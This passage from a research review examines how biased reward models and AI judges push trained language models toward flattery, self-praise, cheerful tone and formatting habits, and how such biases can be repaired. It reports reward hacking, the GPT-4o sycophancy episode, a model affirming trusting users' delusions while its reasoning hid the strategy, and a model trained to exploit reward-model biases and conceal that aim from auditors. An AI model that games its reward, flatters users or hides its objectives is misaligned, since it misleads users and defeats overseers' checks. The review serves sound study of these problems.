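| β | No deduction | Deduction of 0.6 | Deduction of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 7% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 11% | 2% |
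| 0.25 | 74% | 21% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 74% | 0.04% |

Training removes flattery when the evaluator's deduction for harm is larger than its bonus for flattery. When the evaluator misses the harm, as in the first column, it deducts nothing, and flattery increases as fast as if it were harmless. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) strengthens either effect.

The result also depends on how often the model produces a behavior before training. If one answer in 1,000 contains an excellent insight and the evaluator gives it 2 points, twice the bonus for flattery, training at β = 0.5 raises the share of insightful answers to only about 5%, compared with 28% for flattery. A model can easily learn to do more of something it already does often, so it learns simple changes of style more readily than improvements in quality.

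The formula describes the end point of training, and real training usually stops earlier. It also assumes the bonus is the same for every question, but a real evaluator might reward praise for a poem and ignore it in a proof.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use an evaluator without changing the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the evaluator picks the highest-scoring one. If 5% of answers are flattering and any flattering answer outscores every non-flattering one, the chance of picking a flattering answer from 16 is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

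This is an upper limit, because the reward also depends on the answer's other qualities. If the rewards are normally distributed and the bonus is half their standard deviation, the figure is about 10%.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured this for formatting. They trained reward models on data that favoured bold text and lists, then used them to select among answers from the chat model Llama-3-8B. With one answer per question, 42.8% contained bold text. As the number of candidates grew to 256, the share among the selected answers rose to 51.9%. It would have been close to 100% if bold answers had always beaten plain ones, so other differences in reward evidently mattered. The chat model may also use bold text in all its answers to some questions and in none of its answers to others, in which case selection cannot change the share on those questions.

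### Training for "love"

The best evidence on positive tone comes from Meta, whose chatbot lets users mark a message with a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million messages to predict these reactions. They then trained three versions of Llama3-70B, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in each but varying the weight on predicted Love reactions.

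| Weight on love | Responses containing "bye" | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | +28% | −16% |

The changes in Love reactions come from a live test in which each version answered at least a million prompts. They are relative changes, and only about 0.1% of messages received a Love reaction to begin with. The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model.

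The policies also became more cheerful. Han and colleagues confirmed this by running a sentiment classifier and reading the responses, which contained more exclamation marks. Response length changed by at most 2%, so longer answers don't explain the extra hearts. The gains were greatest in role play, relationship support and companionship.

The goodbyes show how a model can learn a bad habit from a genuine human preference. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often use the heart to close a conversation. The reward model was right about that pattern, but the model version trained with the most weight on love began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. In one conversation, it did so turn after turn while the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on love also asked about half as many follow-up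 questions.

The growth was slower than the formula predicts. A weight of 0.1 multiplied the odds of "bye" by about 2.8. Tripling the weight should have cubed that factor and brought the share to about 14%, but the share reached only 2.8%. Training may have stopped well before the optimum, and the helpfulness reward probably counted against unnecessary goodbyes. The three rewards also applied to different sets of prompts, so the formula fits this training only loosely.

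In an often-repeated story, a model trained for positive sentiment steered whatever it was writing towards a wedding. The story appears to be second-hand, with no published experiment behind it, so Meta's goodbyes are much better evidence.

### Self-praise and a planted bonus

Training against an ordinary reward model can also produce self-praise. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compares the answers of two chat models before and after reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model. Both models were based on Llama-3.1-8B, but one wrote out its reasoning before answering and the other answered directly.

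| Change after reinforcement learning | Direct answers | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that praise themselves | +11 percentage points | +22 percentage points |
| Answers that end with engagement bait | +18 percentage points | +23 percentage points |
| Bulleted items per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Words per answer | +166 | +170 |

Self-praise here means phrases such as "Here is a comprehensive response". Engagement bait means a closing offer such as "Would you like to hear about some ways you can do X?" Neither praises the user, and Bhaskar and colleagues did not test whether the reward model favours either one when the rest of the answer stays the same. The answers also became much longer, which left more room for both. The reward model may have rewarded length or thoroughness, with self-praise as a side effect.

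Meta's policies learned to close conversations, while these models learned to prolong them. Separate shortcuts would predict these opposite habits, but a single preference for friendly text would not. Hearts tend to come at the end of a conversation, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons of answers may give a higher score to an answer that offers more help.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested cause and effect more cleanly by introducing a bias themselves. They added half a standard deviation to the reward of any answer containing "absolutely" and trained for 100 steps.

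| Training step | Direct answers with "absolutely" | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

A bonus of the same relative size would have only a modest effect in a single round of best-of-16 sampling. Over many steps of training, the word spread to almost all answers, because each small increase made it more common in the next batch. The growth was also sudden, so a developer who checked the direct-answering model at step 40 would have found nothing wrong. The reasoning model exploited the bonus sooner, but one pair of training runs is too little evidence to conclude that reasoning models generally do.

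### Why repeated rounds make it worse

Zhang and colleagues compared training methods that used the same biased reward model. To build it, they removed examples with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer was preferred. These pairs made up 0.7% of the data for bold text and 1.4% for lists. The resulting reward model preferred the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 83% of the time and the list version 80% of the time.

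They used this reward model to train a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold text. In offline training, the model writes its answers once, the reward model ranks them, and the model learns from that fixed set. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score. DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method.

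| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 45% |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 56% |
| Online PPO | 22.7% | 47% |

Offline DPO and the three-round online version used the same total number of prompts, about 60,000. After its first round, on a third of those prompts, the online version was about as biased as the offline version was after all of them. Newly generated answers therefore seem to matter more than the amount of data.

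The formula suggests why. In their online DPO, Zhang and colleagues replaced the starting model π₀ with the latest policy after each round, so the penalty no longer counted changes made in earlier rounds. If each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 7.4, a 5% rate becomes 28% after one round, 74% after two and 95% after three. This case is idealised, but it shows that a penalty that looks strict in each round may do little to limit the total change over several rounds.

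The results are for formatting, which is easy to add to almost any answer. Cheerfulness and compliments are about as easy to add, so they could plausibly grow in the same way. But agreeing with a mistaken user changes what the answer says. An evaluator that recognises the error can deduct points for it, which would slow or reverse the growth.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. These behaviours include agreement as well as praise, and some, such as fuelling anger, are not positive in tone.

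OpenAI gave two explanations for GPT-4o's sycophancy. The first, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also said that desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, can have unintended side effects.

The company's second, more specific explanation was that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as writing that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

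Suppose, for example, that the primary reward subtracts 1 point for flattery and the thumbs reward adds 2. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 20%, flattery loses 0.4 points overall, and training makes it rarer. If the split shifts to 60% and 40%, flattery gains 0.2 points and becomes more common. A developer who tested each reward separately would find no change, because only the weights have changed.

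The episode is strong evidence that this can happen in a major product, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI's account is credible because the company knows its own training and was admitting a mistake. But it changed several things at once, and outsiders can't repeat the training with the thumbs reward removed to see whether the sycophancy disappears.

### A habit, a picture of the reader or an aim

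A policy that flatters more after training could have learned any of three things. It may have learned a fixed habit, such as opening every answer with a compliment. It may have learned to adjust its flattery to the readers or situations that reward it. Or it may have learned, more generally, to do whatever it predicts an evaluator will score highly, including things that training never rewarded.

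These possibilities predict different behaviour in new situations. A fixed habit should show up even where it isn't rewarded. Meta's repeated goodbyes and the planted "absolutely" both look like fixed habits, though neither experiment tested for anything more complicated.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested the second possibility. Simulated users asked Qwen3-30B-A3B whether a delusional idea was true, and summaries of past chats showed whether each user trusted AI uncritically or was sceptical of it. The reward favoured answers that agreed with the delusion when the user was trusting, and sensible answers when the user was sceptical.

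Reinforcement learning taught the model to distinguish trusting users from sceptical ones. It tended to support the delusions of the trusting users and refute those of the sceptical ones. In the paper's example of a bad answer, a user wonders whether new streetlights are watching them. The reply calls the user's intuition "exceptionally perceptive" and cites a supposed study of sensors in streetlights.

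The model's written reasoning rarely explained why it agreed with one user and corrected another, so reading it would often not reveal the strategy. Testing the model only with sceptical questions would miss the problem too.

Biddulph and Carroll designed this reward to differ between users, so the experiment shows that a model can learn the distinction but not that models usually do. Ordinary user feedback might contain a similar pattern, because people who enjoy agreement presumably give more thumbs-up ratings to responses that agree with them.

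Another of their tests used an evaluator whose grades were influenced by what an answer said about itself. The model had to connect two words through a chain of common phrases and then list possible faults in each link. A language model graded the links after reading the whole response, including the self-criticism. Optimized models often stopped listing faults and called doubtful links valid instead. In one example, the model defended "nowhere in" as an established phrase. Calling a doubtful link valid is close to self-praise, and it raises the grade for the same reason that favourable wording helps a paper with an AI reviewer.

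The researchers also optimized the model's instructions instead of its weights. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions to earn more reward. The resulting instructions usually described the exploit explicitly, so developers could use this method to see what a model would learn from a reward before training on it.

### A model built to please reward models

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic studied the third possibility, a general aim, in an experiment reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They built a model that exploits the errors of reward models, so that other researchers could practise finding such a flaw. They started from Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented 52 reward-model biases, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish, and a preference for Chinese-language answers that compliment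 the user.

First, they trained the model on more than 500,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional Oxford study that had found these biases. The documents said plainly that users did not share the preferences. Next, they trained the model on examples of answers that exploited 47 of the biases. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward for exploiting the same 47. They held back the other five, including the one about compliments, and filtered out examples in which those five could have applied.

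The table gives the share of suitable answers in which the model exploited a bias, with margins of error of 2 to 4 points.

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates are above zero because some answers fit a bias by chance. Some recipes, for example, include chocolate anyway. Learning about the biases had little effect by itself, but once training rewarded the model for exploiting some of them, it also exploited the others more. Two further runs with different sets of held-out biases gave similar results. When Marks and colleagues left out the documents, the behaviour spread far less, so the spread evidently depended on what the model had learned from the documents.

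To test whether the model had learned more than the behaviours listed in the fictional Oxford study, Marks and colleagues gave it news articles, one of which announced a new bias in reward models, such as a preference for blocks of computer code. They then asked about an unrelated article. In control versions, the article attributed the preference to someone else, such as mathematicians. After training, the model followed the preference more often when it belonged to reward models, and this gap grew by 11 percentage points over training. This is good evidence that the model learned a general tendency, though it was far from consistent in following it.

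The researchers also trained the model to hide what it was doing. The share of hostile questions that got it to discuss the biases fell from about 40% to 3%. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three with access to the training data discovered its aim, and the one that could only talk to the model didn't.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and the same documents. They used DPO instead of reinforcement learning, pairing answers that exploited many biases with answers that exploited few. Exploitation again spread to the five held-out biases.

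Simple fine-tuning on the exploitative answers, by contrast, increased exploitation of the trained biases but slightly reduced exploitation of the held-out ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter may have missed some examples in which the answer could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't, which would have taught the model not to exploit it. Whether exploitation spreads to held-out biases can depend on the training method, even when the examples are the same.

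The replication also weakens the case for a general aim. When a news article announced a new bias, the Llama model followed it only slightly more often if the article attributed the bias to reward models, and the margins of error largely overlapped. This makes it harder to dismiss the sceptic's explanation that this model had learned to follow a particular list. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited several unrelated biases and when it read the documents about them. That suggests a common mechanism, although in the original Llama model the same feature responded mainly to technical writing.

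Both models are artificial in relevant ways. Researchers told them which behaviours reward models score highly, rewarded them for dozens of exploits at once and trained them without a real reward model. Marks and colleagues did not use one because real reward models penalise the invented behaviours.

Real biases could still spread this way. A model trained on recent text has probably read that reward models favour agreement with the user, and it might start agreeing with users more after training rewards it for exploiting some other weakness. These experiments suggest that this is possible but don't indicate how likely it is in ordinary training.

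### Why passing several evaluators proves little

Developers often check a trained policy with evaluators it wasn't trained against. This catches a quirk of one evaluator but misses a bias that all the evaluators share, as with the juries of safety judges.

If several evaluators share a bias, training a model against one of them moves the model towards answers that this evaluator overrates, and so towards answers that the others overrate too.

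Averaging the scores of several reward models has the same limitation. If three reward models each give 1.5 points for a different quirk, and all give 1 point for flattery, then each quirk is worth only 0.5 points in the average while flattery is still worth 1, so flattery becomes the best thing to exploit.

Evaluators share some preferences of this kind. Zhang and colleagues tested seven, including GPT-4 Turbo as a judge and several reward models, on pairs of answers that differed in one feature. Six of the seven chose the version with bold text at least 77% of the time. The seven agreed less about features closer to a positive tone. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with an exclamation mark 80.5% of the time and the version with an affirmative opening such as "Sure" about 89%. Of the other six, three favoured exclamation marks and three disfavoured them. A second evaluator might therefore catch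 excessive exclamation marks, depending on which one the developer picks, but would probably miss excessive bold text.

The same study shows how a shared bias can make training look more successful than it is. As the online DPO policy's answers filled with bold text, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a popular test of chat models, rose from 10% to 33%. GPT-4 judges that test, and it is also biased toward bold text. Scores on tests with checkable answers barely moved, going from 30.0% to 30.7% on a mathematics test and from 63.4% to 62.8% on a programming test. The training wasn't meant to teach mathematics, so the chat answers may still have improved, but we can't tell from the win rate how much of the gain came from formatting.

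Reinforcement learning made Bhaskar and colleagues' reasoning model worse at following some instructions, but the AI judge in AlpacaEval 2 did not reveal the problem. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 29.7% to 52.3%, while its score fell from 56.0% to 36.4% on IFEval, which uses simple rules to check whether a model follows instructions such as "do not use commas". The researchers blame the reward model, which has trouble telling whether an answer has followed such instructions.

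People can share the bias too. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's automated evaluations did not catch the sycophancy in GPT-4o before release. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. Those ratings came from the same kind of immediate reaction as the thumbs-up data used in training, so a model trained on that data was likely to do well in the tests.

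## Does a repair for one evaluator work for the others?

The same method can often repair several evaluators, but researchers have had to fit it to each one separately unless the repair is just an instruction in a prompt. Even when fitted separately, a correction that helps one reward model can slightly harm another. These results are more consistent with evaluators learning separate shortcuts than with them sharing one flaw. The evidence is indirect, because none of the studies below repaired one evaluator and then checked whether a second one had improved.

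A developer can try to repair an evaluator by changing what it learns from its labels, editing its internals or changing its instructions. The tests below cover reward models and judges but not guards.

### Repairs in the labels

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built reward models that people can inspect. They started from Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how its model should behave, and had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 criteria. One criterion covers overstated certainty, for example, and another covers excessively harsh feedback. The researchers used 89 of them, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

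r = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β₈₉g₈₉

Each g is a response's score on one criterion, and each β is the weight of that criterion. To find the weights, Gaebler and colleagues gave a language model the whole constitution and asked it to rank several responses to the same prompt. They fitted the weights to these rankings with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that handles more than two responses. They did this separately for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model ranked the responses, scored them on the criteria and later became the policy.

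The constitution discourages sycophancy, so sycophancy should have a negative weight. Its weight was negative for GPT-OSS, close to zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. The judges were all given the same written principles, so the positive weight seems more likely to be specific to Gemma than shared by the judges.

The reward model learns a judge's bias from the judge's rankings. Suppose a user loves their own poem, and the judge ranks a reply that overrates the poem above an honest one. If this happens often, a positive weight on sycophancy predicts the rankings better than a negative one. With a weight of 0.3, a reply that scores 3 points higher on sycophancy gains 0.9 points of reward, which gives it a 71% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. An ordinary reward model could learn the same preference from these rankings, but it would have no single weight that shows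 it.

The researchers also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. The rankings still determine how much each criterion matters, but they can't reverse its direction. In the poem example, the weight on sycophancy would probably end up at zero, so inflating the rating would neither raise nor lower a reply's score directly. It might still raise the score indirectly if inflated replies also did well on a criterion such as care for the user's situation.

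Gaebler and colleagues therefore tested an explicit penalty. For each training prompt, they picked the candidate response with the highest adjusted reward and fine-tuned the model on it. They then asked the trained model to rate a text out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. As the penalty grew, the gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models. The models had trained on feedback about poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for written arguments. Results were similar when the researchers added the penalty to the sign-constrained reward model. They don't report the effect of the sign constraint alone.

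A penalty on sycophancy could teach a model to contradict users. To prevent this, the researchers put an equal penalty on "performative independence", which means moving away from what the user wants to hear. They measured both behaviours by removing the user's opinion from the prompt, asking the model again and comparing the substance of the two answers. Their first sycophancy criterion looked for features such as praise, but they replaced it because praise can be deserved.

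The penalty had few visible side effects. Scores on 200 general-knowledge questions stayed broadly stable. Some trained models followed instructions less well than the originals, but the decline didn't consistently worsen as the penalty grew. The policies were also trained offline on a fixed set of candidates, so they had few chances to exploit errors in the scoring.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed preference labels for job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes, then trained both ordinary and rubric-based reward models on them. The ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the policy, which also began to give more stereotyped film recommendations. The rubric-based ones passed on very little of it, even without sign constraints. Their discrimination criterion records whether a response treats men and women differently but not whom it favours, so the reward model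 could not directly represent a preference for stereotypes. This protection doesn't extend to sycophancy, which has its own criterion and can therefore receive a positive weight, as it did with Gemma.

A developer can also write the grading rules by hand. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on its language model, describes training that combines tasks with checkable answers and tasks where the model grades its own outputs against a rubric. A rule in such a rubric could mark down answers that open with a compliment or explain why they are good. This would target the self-praise that Bhaskar and colleagues saw after reinforcement learning, but not agreement with a mistaken user. It might also penalise deserved praise, as Gaebler and colleagues found with their first criterion.

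### Repairs inside the scorer

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) corrected reward models during scoring, without retraining them. The correction covers five formatting features: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, bold text and exclamation marks. Exclamation marks are the closest of these to a cheerful tone.

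For each feature, the researchers looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with the amount of that feature in 500 examples. When the reward model scored a new answer, they replaced each of these neurons' activity with its median value. The neurons then contributed the same amount whether an answer had ten exclamation marks or none. The researchers chose the number of neurons separately for each reward model, settling on 1.7% of all neurons in GRM, which has 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% in the larger FsfairX.

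The table gives the results for exclamation marks. The last row gives the average number of marks in answers from Gemma-2-9B after DPO training on preferences labelled by each reward model. The average was 0.42 before this training.

| Measure | GRM, original | GRM, corrected | FsfairX, original | FsfairX, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the better answer has fewer marks | 85.6% | 85.6% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
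| Accuracy on all of RewardBench | 89.0% | 89.1% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Pairs in which the reward model chose the answer with more marks | 67.6% | 61.9% | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| Marks per answer from the trained policy | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The correction barely reduced accuracy, but it also changed little. It clearly reduced GRM's preference for exclamation marks when GRM labelled the training data, but the resulting policy used about as many exclamation marks as before. For FsfairX, the improvement in the first row appears to be a single pair out of 97. FsfairX already had hardly any preference for exclamation marks, and training on its labels made the policy use fewer.

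Policies trained with the corrected reward models did better on AlpacaEval 2 in most cases. However, GPT-4 Turbo judged that test, and Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo prefers answers with exclamation marks, so the test isn't a neutral check on this kind of repair.

BiasReducer, which edits the weights a reward model applies to its final activations, gives more direct evidence on sycophancy. Liu and colleagues prepared separate edits for seven attributes, including sycophancy and emoji or exclamation marks, but none for positive tone in general. For each attribute, they chose the edit strength that changed the rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 percentage points.

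To choose edits for a new set of answers, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the original reward varies with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It combines the two rankings and applies up to four edits, without information about which answers are better. This raised the average accuracy of five reward models on JudgeBiasBench from 67.0% to 73.9%.

Liu and colleagues also applied only the sycophancy edit everywhere. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points. In RM-Bench-Hard, the better answer has the plainer style, and in Arena-StyleConflict, people preferred the shorter answer.

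| Reward model | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 | +6.1 | +1.3 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | +4.0 | +8.5 | +6.6 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | +11.0 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| InternLM2-7B | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.4 |

Although Liu and colleagues fitted the edit to each reward model, it helped three, made little difference to InternLM2 and slightly harmed RM-Mistral. If the models shared a single flaw, the gains should have been more consistent. But these benchmarks mix several biases, and the researchers don't report separate accuracy for the sycophancy or sentiment questions, so the edit may have reduced sycophancy in RM-Mistral without improving its overall accuracy.

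When Liu and colleagues trained policies against RM-Mistral, they used the full method instead of this single edit. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 100 answers from each policy. It rated 8% of Qwen3-4B's answers sycophantic after training with the original reward model and 4% after training with the edited one. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 11% and 3%. Both models' rates were 6% before training, so the original reward model seems to have made them slightly more sycophantic and the edited one slightly less. The difference between the two reward models is only four answers for Qwen3-4B and eight for Llama-3.2-3B, and some of the improvement may come from edits to other attributes, such as length.

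The benchmarks can't rule out overcorrection. At a strength of 1, the edit removes the reward's linear link with the attribute, but the researchers allowed strengths of up to 2, which can reverse the link. As with bias-aware training, a reward model could then score well by penalizing the style feature, because that feature usually appears in the worse answer in all three benchmarks. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, because in many ordinary preference pairs the better answer is the longer or more agreeable one.

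In principle, developers could apply the same kind of edit to other evaluators. A guard that chooses between the words "safe" and "unsafe" computes a score for each word from its final activations, and the difference between those scores works like a reward. Developers would still have to find the direction for flattery or cheerfulness separately in each guard, because a direction found in one model does not apply to another with different activations.

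### Repairs in the prompt

Telling a judge about a bias requires no access to its internals, so it is the easiest repair to move from one judge to another. Yin, Wu and colleagues tried two versions on three judges in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026). In the first, the instructions describe the bias and warn the judge about it before it compares two answers. In the second, the judge gives a verdict, checks whether the bias influenced it and decides again.

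The researchers tested seven biases, including sentiment bias, a preference for positively framed answers. The sentiment test used 500 science questions. The researchers also tried a separate critic, an 8-billion-parameter model that others had trained to detect four biases, including sentiment. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer in the sentiment test.

| Judge | Ordinary instructions | Warned | Criticised its own verdict | Separate critic |
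|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% | 88.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.9% | 81.2% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

Self-criticism helped all three judges, by 3.2 to 3.6 points. Each of these gains is only slightly larger than the margin of error for a test of this size, though three gains in the same direction are unlikely to be pure luck. A warning helped Claude most but did nothing for gpt-oss-120b.

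It's less clear that the judges were correcting a sentiment bias. Yin and colleagues don't report how often the judges got the same questions right without emotional wording, so some of the errors may have been ordinary science mistakes, which a second look could also fix. When the researchers asked Claude to check for "any systematic bias" without naming one, its accuracy was 90.2%, as good as when they named sentiment. This would make sense if much of the benefit came from reconsidering the answer.

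When the wrong answer cited fabricated authorities, self-criticism corrected 28 of 106 wrong verdicts, while a warning in advance corrected 62. In its critiques, Claude often recognised that a citation was fake and the claim false, yet still concluded that the verdict was unbiased.

Neither method requires training, but self-criticism takes extra computation for every verdict. Warnings also lowered accuracy slightly in some tests. A warning about attractive formatting lowered it by 0.4 to 0.8 points for all three judges.

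The researchers report that self-criticism didn't turn correct verdicts into wrong ones in the fake-authority test, but they don't report whether it did so in the sentiment test. In the three tests they built, the attractive feature always appears in the wrong answer, so those tests can't reveal overcorrection. Neither can the sentiment test if it works the same way. The researchers also didn't train a policy against the corrected judges.

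The separate critic comes closest to a repair that works across evaluators, because one trained model improved the sentiment verdicts of three different judges. It was much less reliable with the biases it hadn't trained on, which were fake authorities, confident wording and formatting. There it made the judges less accurate in five of nine cases, which suggests it hadn't learned to recognise a general weakness for attractive presentation.

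Warnings may work less well on older and smaller judges. When Hwang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B a warning, the warning helped against only some kinds of persuasion.

### Repairs that move the problem

Removing one bias from an evaluator can increase the effect of another. Suppose an evaluator gives a bonus of 1 point to flattering answers and 1 point to overconfident ones. Before training, 5% of a model's answers are flattering, 5% are overconfident and the rest are plain. With β = 0.5, the formula for the best possible policy gives flattering and overconfident answers a share of about 22% each after training. If the developer removes only the bonus for flattery, flattering answers fall to about 4%. Overconfident answers rise to 28%, although their reward is unchanged, because the share that flattering answers lose is divided between the other two kinds.

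*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a real case of this. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token in the answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence. Accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. This may be partly because leaving out caveats is an easy way to shorten an answer.

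Shinoda and colleagues saw something similar with exclamation marks. When they corrected GRM only for length, using two existing methods, Gemma-2-9B used 0.66 or 0.62 exclamation marks per answer, compared with 0.50 without correction. The numbers are small, but a developer who measured only length would have counted both corrections as successes. The same two methods didn't increase exclamation marks with FsfairX, so the side effect also depended on the reward model.

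Benchmark accuracy can't show whether a repair worked. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that a successful repair, a shifted bias and an overcorrection can produce identical scores on a fixed set of answers, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every answer. This is because a policy trained against the repaired evaluator writes different answers from those in the benchmark. The paper also reviews 30 published works on repairing such biases, none of which reported enough evidence to establish success.

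They recommend optimizing at least two different starting models against the repaired evaluator, through training or best-of-n sampling, and then measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness. By this standard, the self-criticising judges remain untested. The rubric-based rewards come closer to meeting it because Gaebler and colleagues trained three models and checked some behaviours they hadn't targeted. But they warn that a policy could next exploit any behaviour missing from the rubric.
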